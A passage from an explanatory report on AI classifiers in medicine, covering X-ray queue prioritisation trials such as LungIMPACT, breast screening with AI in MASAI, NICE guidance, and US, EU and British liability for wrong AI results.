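(4 × 1 + 1 × 3.5) / 5 = 1.5

But the cancer that the model missed is among the 80, so its expected reading day moves from 3 to 3.5. Staff read no faster than before, so the average for all 100 patients is still day 3, and flagged patients are read earlier only because others are read later.

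Suppose a department receives 20 new X-rays a day, reads 20 a day, and always has 80 waiting. If staff read them in order of arrival, each patient waits 4 days. If the model flags 4 of each day's 20 and staff read those at once, they have time for only 16 of the others, so an unflagged patient waits 80/16 = 5 days. If staff fall behind, the growing backlog consists entirely of patients the model did not flag.

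The benefit also shrinks when a model flags too many images. If a model flagged 60 of the original 100 images and caught all five cancers, they would be reached on day 2 on average, later than with the model that flagged 20 images and missed one cancer.

### When the delay lies in the CT appointment

Faster reading may not bring the diagnosis forward. If a hospital has one CT slot a day for patients with suspicious X-rays and 15 people are already waiting, the next free slots are on days 16 to 20.

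If staff read the X-rays in random order, they find the five cancers between days 1 and 5. If they read the flagged X-rays first, they find four on day 1 and the fifth later. The patients take the same five scan slots either way, so the average scan is still on day 18. Reading the flagged X-rays first brings the average report forward by a day and a half, but the patients then wait that much longer for the scanner.

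This assumes that nobody else joins the CT queue in those few days. If others do, an early report can move a patient up a place or two, but the patients they pass will wait longer. To get everyone scanned sooner, the hospital has to add slots. It could also reserve some for same-day scans, but then other patients would wait longer.

### The LungIMPACT trial

Woznitza and colleagues tested prioritisation at five English NHS trusts between July 2023 and December 2024 and analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by GPs and other primary care staff. The software, qXR from the Indian company Qure.ai, looks for 29 kinds of finding.

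The trial randomised weekdays. On some days, qXR sent an alert for every X-ray it classed as abnormal, so that staff could read it immediately. On the others, it sent no alerts, but readers still saw its marks when they opened an image. The trial therefore tested the effect of changing the reading order, not of using AI in general.

| | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
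| Median time to report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scans within 72 hours | 236 | 241 |
| Median time to CT, for scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Median time to urgent referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Median time to lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Median time to treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

The only statistically significant difference in waiting time was in the wait for reporting. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ significantly.

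The confidence interval for the time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so the trial cannot rule out a gain of about a week. But faster reading alone could hardly have produced a gain that large. The median report came 13 hours sooner, which would have shortened the 46 days to diagnosis by only about half a day, even if none of that time was lost later. Flagged patients probably gained more, but the typical X-ray waited only two days to begin with.

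The 13 hours may also overstate what a hospital would gain from using AI to prioritise X-rays every day. X-rays from neighbouring days can wait in the same queue, so an alert could move one patient ahead of someone X-rayed the day before, when the alerts were off. This would delay reports in the comparison group and exaggerate the benefit of prioritisation.

More patients had a CT within 14 days with prioritisation (1,452 of 42,833, or 3.4%) than without it (1,314 of 44,112, or 3.0%). Woznitza and colleagues compared the waits of patients scanned in that period, which cannot show whether more patients got a scan. A simple calculation suggests that the difference in scan rates is unlikely to be chance, although it ignores that the trial randomised days, not patients. Interim results, described in AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*, had also pointed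 to faster CT scans. But any extra early scans did not lead to noticeably earlier diagnoses, or to more of them. Doctors diagnosed 269 lung cancers in the prioritised group and 289 in the other.

### Cancers the model missed and false alarms

Across both groups, qXR marked something abnormal on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 patients with lung cancer. It marked nothing abnormal for the other 55, about one in ten, as with the missed cancer in the queue example. The figure of 503 overstates how well the model detected cancer, because any abnormality counted, even an enlarged heart.

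| Reader's report | qXR | Patients with cancer | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

The 12-day gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. The table combines days with and without prioritisation, so it cannot show whether a lower place in the queue delayed anyone.

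A model is more likely to miss cancers that are small or partly hidden, and some of those may be the most curable. If so, ordering the queue by what the model detects would delay some of the patients who would benefit most from a fast diagnosis. One radiologist in Glasgow told Steel and colleagues about several cancers that qXR had not flagged, including significant lung nodules on X-rays it had classified as normal.

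Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few clear reader errors among the 53 patients in the third row, so AI may have less opportunity to improve the reading itself than that number suggests. The readers also had qXR's marks available when they wrote their reports, so at least some readers had probably considered a mark and rejected it.

Readers had plenty of reasons to reject them. The model and the report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's summary gives 6,750, but that figure includes 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.)

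False alarms weaken prioritisation by filling the front of the queue, as in the example of the model that flagged 60 images. In the trial, qXR marked an opacity, a pale patch that can have many causes, on at least a fifth of all X-rays. False alarms can also slow readers. The LungIMPACT readers reported dismissing most of them quickly, but a radiologist in Glasgow estimated reading perhaps 1,400 X-rays a week with qXR instead of 1,500. At that rate, a department that had only just been keeping up would fall behind, and unflagged patients would wait longer.

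### Studies that changed more than the order of reading

An earlier trial without AI did shorten the time to diagnosis. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, tested a service in which a radiographer reported the X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT the same day. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days, compared with 63 under the usual arrangement. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the true effect could be much smaller. Still, the service removed the wait for both the report and the CT, whereas LungIMPACT deliberately left the rest of the route to diagnosis unchanged.

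NHS Grampian in Scotland introduced AI together with an extra radiologist, more administrative support and a member of staff to guide patients through their tests. In an evaluation with 68 lung cancers, the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51. Nobody can tell how much of that difference was due to the AI. SHTG (2024), which assesses health technologies for NHS Scotland, called the results inconclusive and found that the new arrangement cost £3.59 more per X-ray.

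The Glasgow trial, RADICAL, also used qXR. Nine hospitals in three sectors of the city's health board took part, and the sectors began using the software two months apart. In this stepped-wedge design, researchers compare hospitals that have started with those that have not, while allowing for changes over time. The University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* reports a total of 87,000 X-rays.

RADICAL also changed what happened after an alert. Usually the report goes back to the GP, who tells the patient and requests the CT. In RADICAL, hospital administrators could directly phone patients with an urgent suspected cancer. The call alarmed a few patients, and the health board reminded GPs to warn people that an immediate CT was possible.

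The team does not appear to have published its results on waiting times. Most of the staff who spoke to Steel and colleagues believed patients got a CT sooner, and one patient with lung cancer described being scanned within three or four days and treated within three weeks. But the researchers interviewed only 16 staff and 8 patients, two of whom had cancer, and several of the staff's more sceptical colleagues had refused to use the software.

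RADICAL's main outcome may not settle the matter either. According to Veeva's *Radiograph accelerated detection and identification of cancer in the lung*, it is the time from the X-ray to a decision about whether to recommend a CT. In LungIMPACT, reports came sooner but diagnoses did not, so RADICAL could succeed on its main outcome without patients being treated any sooner. The dates of the scans and diagnoses will matter more.

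### NICE's position and the national roll-out

*Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* does not recommend routine use of any product for patients referred by GPs, although NICE accepts that slow reports can delay a CT, a diagnosis and treatment. It lists 13 products, including qXR, that need more research. Hospitals can fund them through the company, a research project or money from outside the core NHS budget. Hospitals that already use one may continue only as part of an evaluation, and a clinician must also review the X-rays.

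The main reason is a lack of evidence about this group of patients. *Artificial intelligence software for analysing chest X-ray images*, a publicly funded evidence review, calls for research on how accurately clinicians find nodules and cancers with the software, and how it affects their decisions and patients' health. The reviewers could only outline a cost-effectiveness model because they lacked the figures to run it. According to Woznitza and colleagues, NICE is also concerned that frequent false alarms may lead readers to ignore the software, or to relax when it finds nothing.

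NICE last reviewed the guidance in February 2025, before the LungIMPACT results, and plans to revisit it if new evidence is likely to change the recommendations. Clinical Services Journal's *Faster, fairer access to HealthTech under new national programme* lists AI for chest X-rays among the topics in a new NICE programme, so NICE may make a new decision.

In June 2026 the UK government announced £20 million to bring AI for chest X-rays to every NHS trust in England by 2029. About half the trusts already had it at the time. The government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* states that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of 4 days, compared with 8 days "for the most complex cases previously". Quinn's *AI rollout in NHS to increase* reports that these figures come from 25 trusts.

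These figures are weak evidence that patients get faster diagnoses. An average for all scans would naturally be lower than an average for the most complex ones. Even if both figures cover only complex cases, they come from two different periods, and other things may have changed between them. They also measure the time to read a scan, the one step that LungIMPACT found prioritisation could speed up. The roll-out might still be worthwhile if AI helps readers notice cancers they would have missed. LungIMPACT did not test this because readers had the AI in both groups.

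### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Swedish breast screening has successfully used a model to help decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Normally, two radiologists read every one. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that arrangement or to one in which a model first scored the mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could also see the model's score and, for the higher scores, its marks on the image.

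Screening found 338 cancers in the AI-supported group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the other group (5.0 per 1,000). Radiologists did 44% fewer readings for the AI-supported group.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next and include cancers that the first screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set.

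MASAI does not show that a model could sort chest X-rays just as safely. Cancer was about as common in the two trials, at roughly 0.6% of X-rays in LungIMPACT and 0.5% to 0.6% of women in MASAI, but most of the readings saved in MASAI came from dropping a second reader. A chest X-ray normally has only one reader, so dropping that reader would leave some patients with no human reading at all, which MASAI did not test.

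The patients differ too. Women at screening usually have no symptoms, so a clear mammogram normally means that they go home until the next round, whereas a patient who is coughing up blood still needs an explanation after a clear chest X-ray. The 33 LungIMPACT patients whose X-rays were classed as normal by both the reader and the model typically waited 177 days for a diagnosis, and a second normal result, from a computer, could make a GP less likely to keep looking. People with chest symptoms also often have infections, heart disease or old scars, all of which can make a model flag an X-ray for reasons unrelated to cancer.

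Finally, MASAI measured which cancers the radiologists found, not how quickly the women were treated. Its success therefore does not contradict the LungIMPACT result.

### Who answers for a patient the model moved down the queue

The radiologist or radiographer who signs the report is responsible for its contents, but the hospital is responsible for how long the X-ray waited. Its managers and senior radiologists chose the software and decided which findings would move an X-ray up the queue and how many people would read the rest. Under NICE's guidance, healthcare providers should also have arrangements for reviewing, authorising and monitoring new devices. If the model missed a cancer that it should have caught according to its published performance, the manufacturer should also explain why.

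Some radiologists in Glasgow worried about liability before the software arrived, but they soon became comfortable overruling it. They could do so because they had the image, the patient's history and the software's answer in front of them. When an X-ray is waiting far down the queue, no radiologist has opened it, so nobody can overrule the software.

The patient is unlikely to object either. None of the eight patients in the Glasgow interviews knew that software had analysed their X-ray until they received a letter about the research. The GP knows the symptoms and could ask for a faster report, but only if the hospital tells GPs that an X-ray is still waiting.

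A hospital can limit the harm from cancers the model misses by setting a maximum wait, after which staff read an X-ray whatever the model's result. It can also move an X-ray forward when the GP has noted an alarming symptom, even if the model finds nothing. To investigate a late diagnosis, the hospital needs a record of the model's result, the X-ray's place in the queue and when somebody first opened it. The signed report alone would not show whether the model had delayed the diagnosis by half a day or two weeks.

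## American liability: mock juries, court cases and the doctors' proposal

In the United States, a patient seeking compensation for a missed or late diagnosis usually has to prove negligence. Two experiments with mock jurors suggest that a radiologist is harder to defend when an AI detected what the radiologist missed. In a 2023 case about a heart screening program, Alabama's Supreme Court rejected a negligence claim against the developer, but on narrow grounds. The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, now wants laws that would move some liability from doctors to developers and hospitals.

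### What the patient has to prove

Negligence has four parts: duty, standard of care, causation and harm. A radiologist who reads a patient's scan owes that patient a duty of care. The patient must show that the radiologist did less than a reasonably competent radiologist would have done, and that this harmed the patient. Jurors must find each part more likely than not.

Most disputes are about the standard of care and causation. Competent radiologists sometimes miss cancers, so missing one is not negligent in itself. Each side normally calls doctors in the same field to testify about what a competent colleague would have done. Even a careless mistake brings no compensation if the patient would have fared just as badly without it.

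A classifier makes the standard of care harder to determine. If it flags a scan that looks clear to the radiologist, experts may disagree about whether a competent colleague would have ordered another test. Doctors may also have to explain why they did not use a classifier. An earlier AMA brief on state policy listed liability for the "use or non-use" of AI among its concerns.

### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

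Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues recruited 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. Each participant read about a patient or family suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some versions involved no AI. In others, an AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it. Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

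*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) reports that participants answered only one question, whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. The table shows the share who answered "no", which the researchers counted as siding with the patient.

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 65.2% |
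| AI missed it too, and jurors knew its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

(Cheng and Shroff swap the first two brain-bleed figures in one comparison. Their other comparison and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* support the order shown here.)

Participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had found the abnormality the radiologist missed than when the AI had missed it too. The reported p-values (0.001 for the bleed and 0.04 for the cancer) imply that the true gap could be from about 9 to 37 percentage points for the bleed and from about 1 to 26 for the cancer. The radiologist was not clearly better protected when the AI had also missed the abnormality than when there was no AI.

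Bernstein calls the harsher judgement an "AI penalty", but it may be fair, because if software found the bleed, that is some evidence that the bleed was visible. However, the legal standard is a competent radiologist, and an AI may detect things that few radiologists would. Jurors also see only the case that led to a lawsuit, not all the scans on which the same radiologist rightly overruled the same AI.

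Error rates can give jurors some of that missing context. Where the AI had missed the abnormality, the researchers told some participants that 1% of its negative results were wrong (its false omission rate). Support for the patient fell by 16 points in the brain-bleed case and by 9 in the lung cancer case, though the smaller fall could easily be due to chance. Where the AI had found the abnormality, they told some participants that half of its positive results were false. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged radiologists more harshly for disagreeing with the AI, but less so when given error rates. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right until someone tells them otherwise.

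But either figure could mislead a jury. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI misses 10 of them and correctly clears 931 of the other 980. About 1% of its all-clears are wrong (10 of 941), yet it misses half of the bleeds. A juror who hears "1%" may conclude that the bleed was almost impossible to see. And if half of the AI's positive results are false, a flagged scan still has an even chance of showing a bleed, which is a good reason for the radiologist to look at it carefully.

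### One reading or two

The same group then tested whether jurors care how a radiologist uses AI when reading a scan. In an experiment published in Nature Health in March 2026, 282 participants read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, and found no bleed either time.

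Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care after one reading, compared with 53% after two, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The university says participants were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after one reading, but those figures give about 40%. If the two groups were equal in size, the 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

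The two versions correspond to AI as first look and AI as double-check. The radiologist who read the scan twice had also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, so jurors may have valued the extra look, the independent opinion or both. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice, both times after seeing the AI's result, could have separated these effects. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a double reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality.

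A hospital that wanted this protection would need proof of the first reading. The software in the Articulate Pro study provided it by locking the pathologist's report before showing the AI's output. But such a record proves only that somebody opened the case twice, and a second look that lasted three seconds might impress a jury even if it did not make the diagnosis safer.

### How well mock jurors predict verdicts

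These percentages are not the chances of losing a trial, because participants judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, while a real jury would also have to decide whether the mistake caused the injury. Real jurors also hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate before they vote. More than half of the participants sided with the patient even when the scenario involved no AI, whereas American doctors win most of the malpractice cases that reach a verdict.

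The differences between the versions are more believable than the percentages, because the researchers assigned participants at random and changed only a few details. But a few sentences about AI stand out in a short case description and may matter less after a week of testimony. At trial, an expert witness could explain why a competent radiologist would have dismissed the AI's mark. The patient's lawyer, though, could show the jury the scan with the mark on it, which might have more effect than a written description.

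Most malpractice cases settle before trial, and lawyers base their offers partly on what they think a jury would do. The experiments could therefore affect what a hospital pays even if they predict verdicts poorly. Brian Sheppard, a law professor on the team, suggests that hospitals could also use the results when deciding whether to buy an AI product and how doctors should work with it.

Both experiments concern a radiologist who missed an abnormality, so they did not test how jurors would judge a doctor who followed a wrong positive result, such as a surgeon who removed healthy brain tissue because a classifier had named the wrong tumour.

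### Why a radiologist might order another test

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI can overrule it or order another test. Grayson Baird, who leads the Brown laboratory behind both experiments, argues that the risk of a lawsuit encourages radiologists to order the test. If a radiologist overrules the AI and is wrong, the patient's lawyer will use the AI's result as evidence. If the test finds nothing, the patient bears the anxiety and discomfort, and everyone shares the cost.

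The formula for deciding when to treat suspected acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL) can show how large this effect might be. Suppose, with the same illustrative figures, that a needless scan does 1 unit of harm and finding a missed cancer brings 20 units of benefit. The scan is then worthwhile for the patient if the probability of cancer is above about 5%. If the radiologist gives the harm only a tenth of that weight, because somebody else suffers it, the radiologist's threshold falls to 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5%, and fear of a lawsuit would lower it further. A radiologist who has looked at the flagged spot and puts the chance of cancer at 2% would then order a scan that the patient would be better off without.

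Such defensive tests find some cancers, especially if radiologists are too sure of their own reading, but they can also delay other patients. In the LungIMPACT trial of chest X-rays, experts reviewed disagreements between the AI and the report and found nothing that needed action in about four out of five of them. A hospital that ordered a CT scan after every disagreement would quickly lengthen its CT queue.

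During brain surgery there is often no time for another test, so a pathologist who worries about being sued may find it safest to agree with the classifier. That would make automation bias worse. So far this is only a prediction about doctors' behavior, because both experiments measured what jurors thought.

### The heart screening case in Alabama

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic offered up to 31 tests under licence from HeartWise, a company in Texas. According to the court's opinion, reproduced in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, clinic staff did the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into its software. The software compared the measurements with set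 limits and produced a report that labelled each one "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before the company returned it to the clinic.

Sampson's report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him that he was healthy. Seventeen days later he collapsed and died of an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

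His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors for negligence, and HeartWise and the clinic for fraud as well. The trial judge ruled for all of them without a trial. In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court upheld that ruling on the negligence claim against HeartWise, for these reasons:

- **The alleged errors were the doctors' responsibility.** The widow's complaint was about misread tests, a missed diagnosis and the failure to refer her husband to a heart specialist. Under the licence, those tasks belonged to the clinic's doctors.
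- **She did not claim that HeartWise had done its own job badly.** Its job was to enter the data correctly and use accurate limits in its software. She neither alleged nor offered evidence of a mistake in either.
- **She had not properly raised faulty design.** She argued on appeal that HeartWise had chosen inadequate tests, but this was not in her complaint and her experts did not support it. One of them, a cardiologist, said the program suited people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29.
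- **Her claims concerned medical care.** Alabama has a separate statute for those, and both sides agreed that it did not apply to HeartWise.

In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) attributes the outcome to a licence that left final medical decisions to doctors. The licence mattered, but the judges did not treat it as complete protection. They agreed with the widow that a serious mistake in a HeartWise report could foreseeably injure a patient. Another patient might therefore succeed by proving that the company had entered the wrong data or set the wrong limits.

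The court also kept HeartWise in the case, reviving the fraud claim against it because jurors could reasonably conclude that its website had helped persuade Sampson to have the tests. The company's brochure had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation" in finding the right diagnosis. The judges did not decide whether the advertising was false or had contributed to his death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the lower court. One judge disagreed, noting that Sampson had written on a form that he had heard about the clinic from his sister. The ruling means that the wording of a licence may not protect developers from liability for careless claims in their advertisements.

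The court also revived the negligence claims against the doctors and the clinic, but only because those defendants had never asked the trial judge to dismiss them. It did not decide whether they had been negligent.

The ruling is only a rough guide to cases about classifiers. It binds only Alabama courts, and HeartWise's software applied preset limits, whereas a classifier such as Sturgeon learns from examples. A patient suing Sturgeon's developers might look for equivalent faults in the training data or the confidence threshold. The cardiologist's criticism of the clinic would apply more easily to classifiers, because a hospital can also use one on patients for whom it is unsuitable.

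### The TruDi lawsuits

Two women in Texas are suing the company behind TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and plot a route between two points. Erin Ralph had surgery with TruDi in 2022 and Donna Fernihough in 2023. Both allege that the AI contributed to damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and to a stroke.

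Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* reports Ralph's allegation that TruDi misled her surgeon about the position of his instruments. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent knew or should have known that the AI made the system less reliable. She also alleges that the company lowered its safety standards to rush the AI to market and accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the AI.

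Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and Reuters could not verify them. The company argues that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or make it. Acclarent's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused the injuries. Both cases were still under way when Reuters reported on them in February 2026.

These suits concern the product itself and what the company knew about it, whereas the Alabama complaint was mostly about how doctors read the results. Most of the evidence is therefore in the company's files. Before suing, Ralph asked a court to order Acclarent to answer questions under oath. HarrisMartin's *Texas Appeals Court Denies Petition for Pre-Suit Deposition in Device Case* reports that the appeals court refused because she had not shown why this was necessary. Later, a judge's protective order kept reporters from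 seeing some of the material behind the claims.

The same surgeon operated on both women, and he had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) links to a January 2025 court filing in which Ralph sought evidence from him, although he was not a party to her case. If her case reaches a jury, Acclarent could still argue that the surgeon, not the software, caused the injury.

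Reports to the FDA cannot settle that question. The FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury involving TruDi before the company added AI, and has since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events. But these reports don't establish causes, several can describe the same incident, and surgeons may have used the device more often in the later period. An FDA recall notice describes a TruDi software version that could show the tip of a curette, a scraping tool, in the wrong place. Both women, however, had operations with a balloon, and the notice does not connect the fault to either case.

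### What the AMA wants

The AMA's policy-making body, the House of Delegates, voted on 9 November 2026 to seek new laws on AI and liability. According to Bettelheim, the association wants both federal and state legislation that would:

- protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended
- make hospitals, insurers and technology vendors responsible for harmful errors if they required the doctor to use the product
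- oblige AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance

NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* adds that the policy would protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation. If a defective product harms a patient, liability would fall on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor.

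The AMA mainly argues that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. A doctor may be unable to tell that an AI worked from incomplete laboratory results, or that it gave a seriously ill patient a low priority, as could happen with the X-ray queue in LungIMPACT. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a "no-win" position in which doctors have to rely on tools whose workings they cannot see and are still held responsible for the outcome.

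Healthcare providers remain liable in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). He described a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI companies over who will take responsibility for systems that act more independently. One company, Doctronic, has bought malpractice insurance for its AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, which Anderson sees as a sign that developers may accept some of the liability.

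Hospitals generally agree with the AMA that developers and vendors should monitor how their systems perform, because hospitals can't easily find flaws in an opaque model. Hospitals have less reason to welcome liability for tools they require doctors to use. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, has concentrated on regulation. It wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring rules that add work regardless of a product's risk. Less monitoring could make it harder for a patient to prove that a product had become less accurate after its release.

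Legal protection could also weaken doctors' reasons to check the AI's answer. In the Nature Health experiment, a second reading made jurors more lenient, so the threat of a lawsuit gives radiologists a reason to do one. Doctors who cannot be sued would lose that reason, though they would still face professional discipline and care about their patients.

Which doctors were protected would depend largely on how a law defined using a product "as intended". An American pathologist who used Paige Prostate for a first look at a slide, for example, would not be using it as intended. If the instructions require a doctor to examine the slide independently, the protection would cover only doctors who did so. If they say only that the product "supports" the doctor's decision, the protection might also cover a doctor who approved every answer without looking at the slides.

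Protecting doctors who reject an AI's advice would reduce the pressure to order defensive tests. But unconditional protection would cover a radiologist who closed an alert unread as well as one who studied the flagged area for five minutes. Legislators could limit the protection to doctors who examined the image and recorded why they disagreed. Meeting these conditions would take little time for a radiologist with a few alerts a day, but much more for one with hundreds.

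Compulsory insurance would help only patients who win their claims. It would ensure that a small company could pay, but the patient would still have to prove that the product was defective or the company careless. A classifier that misses 5% of cancers, as stated on its label, may not be defective. A patient whose cancer it missed could therefore lose against the developer, and could also lose against the doctor because of the new protection.

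For now this is a lobbying position, not law, and some states are emphasising the doctor's role. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that California has passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when using clinical AI. If a hospital there pressed its doctors to accept an AI's answers, a patient might cite the law against the hospital.

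### One missed leukaemia

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department at 10 p.m. with bruises, bleeding gums and a very low platelet count. A classifier analyses his blood film and does not flag APL. The doctor decides to wait for a haematologist in the morning and does not start the drug ATRA. The man dies of a brain haemorrhage the next evening, and a genetic test later confirms APL.

His family's claim against the doctor would depend on whether a competent emergency doctor would have suspected APL. If so, the lack of a warning from the classifier would be a weak excuse, because guidelines recommend starting ATRA as soon as APL is suspected. The excuse would be weaker still if the hospital had told staff how often the classifier misses the disease.

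The family would also have to show that the delay more likely than not caused his death. Suppose 10% of patients like him die early if they get ATRA at once and 15% if they wait until morning. Out of 100 who wait, 15 die, but 10 of those would have died anyway. The delay therefore probably caused only a third of the deaths, which is too few to meet the standard. By this reasoning, the family can win only if the delay more than doubled the risk of death, though some states allow compensation for a lost chance of survival. A scan showing no bleeding when he arrived could strengthen the family's case. The studies of ATRA delays are observational, so experts for the two sides could reasonably disagree about the figures.

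The hospital may have to pay for the doctor's negligence if it employs the doctor, and it can also be negligent itself. For example, it might have displayed "APL excluded" when the classifier gave no warning, or kept using the classifier after a change of stain made its scores unreliable. If the classifier gave a warning but the laboratory had nobody to read it overnight, the hospital would be the obvious party to sue.

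The Alabama case suggests that, to succeed against the developer, the family would need to identify a fault in the classifier itself and find an expert to support them. A single missed case would not be enough if the classifier performed as the developer had stated. The claim would be stronger if the developer knew that the classifier often missed the microgranular variant of APL and had not told the hospital.

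The table shows how the likely claims would change with the cause of the error, assuming that the family can prove causation.

| What went wrong | Likely claim today | Possible effect of the AMA's policy |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier gave a warning and the doctor dismissed it | Against the doctor | The doctor could claim protection for rejecting the advice |
| The classifier gave no warning and the doctor ignored typical signs of APL | Against the doctor | Protection would depend on whether the doctor had used the classifier as intended |
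| A warning stayed unread until morning | Against the hospital | Probably little change |
| The developer hid a known weakness | Against the developer | The developer would have to carry insurance |
| The classifier made an error within its stated error rate, and everyone used it properly | Probably none that would succeed | The family would still probably receive nothing |

Several of these could happen in the same case, giving each defendant a reason to blame the others. The hospital's records, including the software version and the score it gave the blood film, could help the family show what the doctor saw and when.

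If the hospital had built the classifier itself, as Dana-Farber did with MARLIN, it could not blame an outside vendor, and the family would not have to seek the classifier's test results from a separate company.

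## European and British rules on who answers for a wrong result

Patients in the European Union who are injured by a defective classifier will be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The new rules cover products that go on sale or into use from 9 December 2026, and a hospital that builds its own classifier can count as the manufacturer. Claims that a doctor or hospital used a classifier carelessly still depend on each country's negligence law. Great Britain is keeping its older product law for now, and it is unclear whether that law covers software.

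### Software as a product

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. Under both, the patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer did anything wrong. Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

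The new directive defines software as a product, ending earlier doubt. This applies whether a hospital installs the software on a laptop or uses it over the internet. AI developers count as manufacturers. A developer would probably struggle to avoid liability by arguing that a wrong tumour type is only information, which is not a product, because the directive expressly includes AI systems and states that software can cause damage when it runs.

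Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. University researchers could therefore publish a classifier without taking on this liability, but they would lose the exemption if they charged for it. A company that builds the free software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects too.

A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured patient. A licence that leaves every final decision to the doctor, like the one in the Alabama heart screening case, would not be enough to protect the developer.

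The directive applies to products first supplied or used in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the date by a day. Earlier products stay under the 1985 law, and the two regimes are expected to run side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

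### When a wrong answer is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its design, its instructions and how people can be expected to use it. They cannot call a product defective just because a better one exists, so a patient would not win merely by showing that another classifier had identified the tumour correctly.

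Nobody can expect a classifier to be right every time, so one wrong answer will rarely prove a defect. A pattern of errors would be stronger evidence. Suppose two classifiers each get 3 answers in 100 wrong. The first makes errors across many tumour types and usually gives them low scores. The second makes most of its errors on one type and gives those a score of 0.99. The second would be easier to call defective, because its developer could have found the problem by testing and the high scores give the pathologist no warning.

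Manufacturers cannot make a defective product safe just by listing its dangers in the instructions. They must also allow for predictable human mistakes, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. A patient's lawyer could argue that automation bias is equally predictable, since even experienced pathologists sometimes abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. The courts have not yet considered that argument under the new law.

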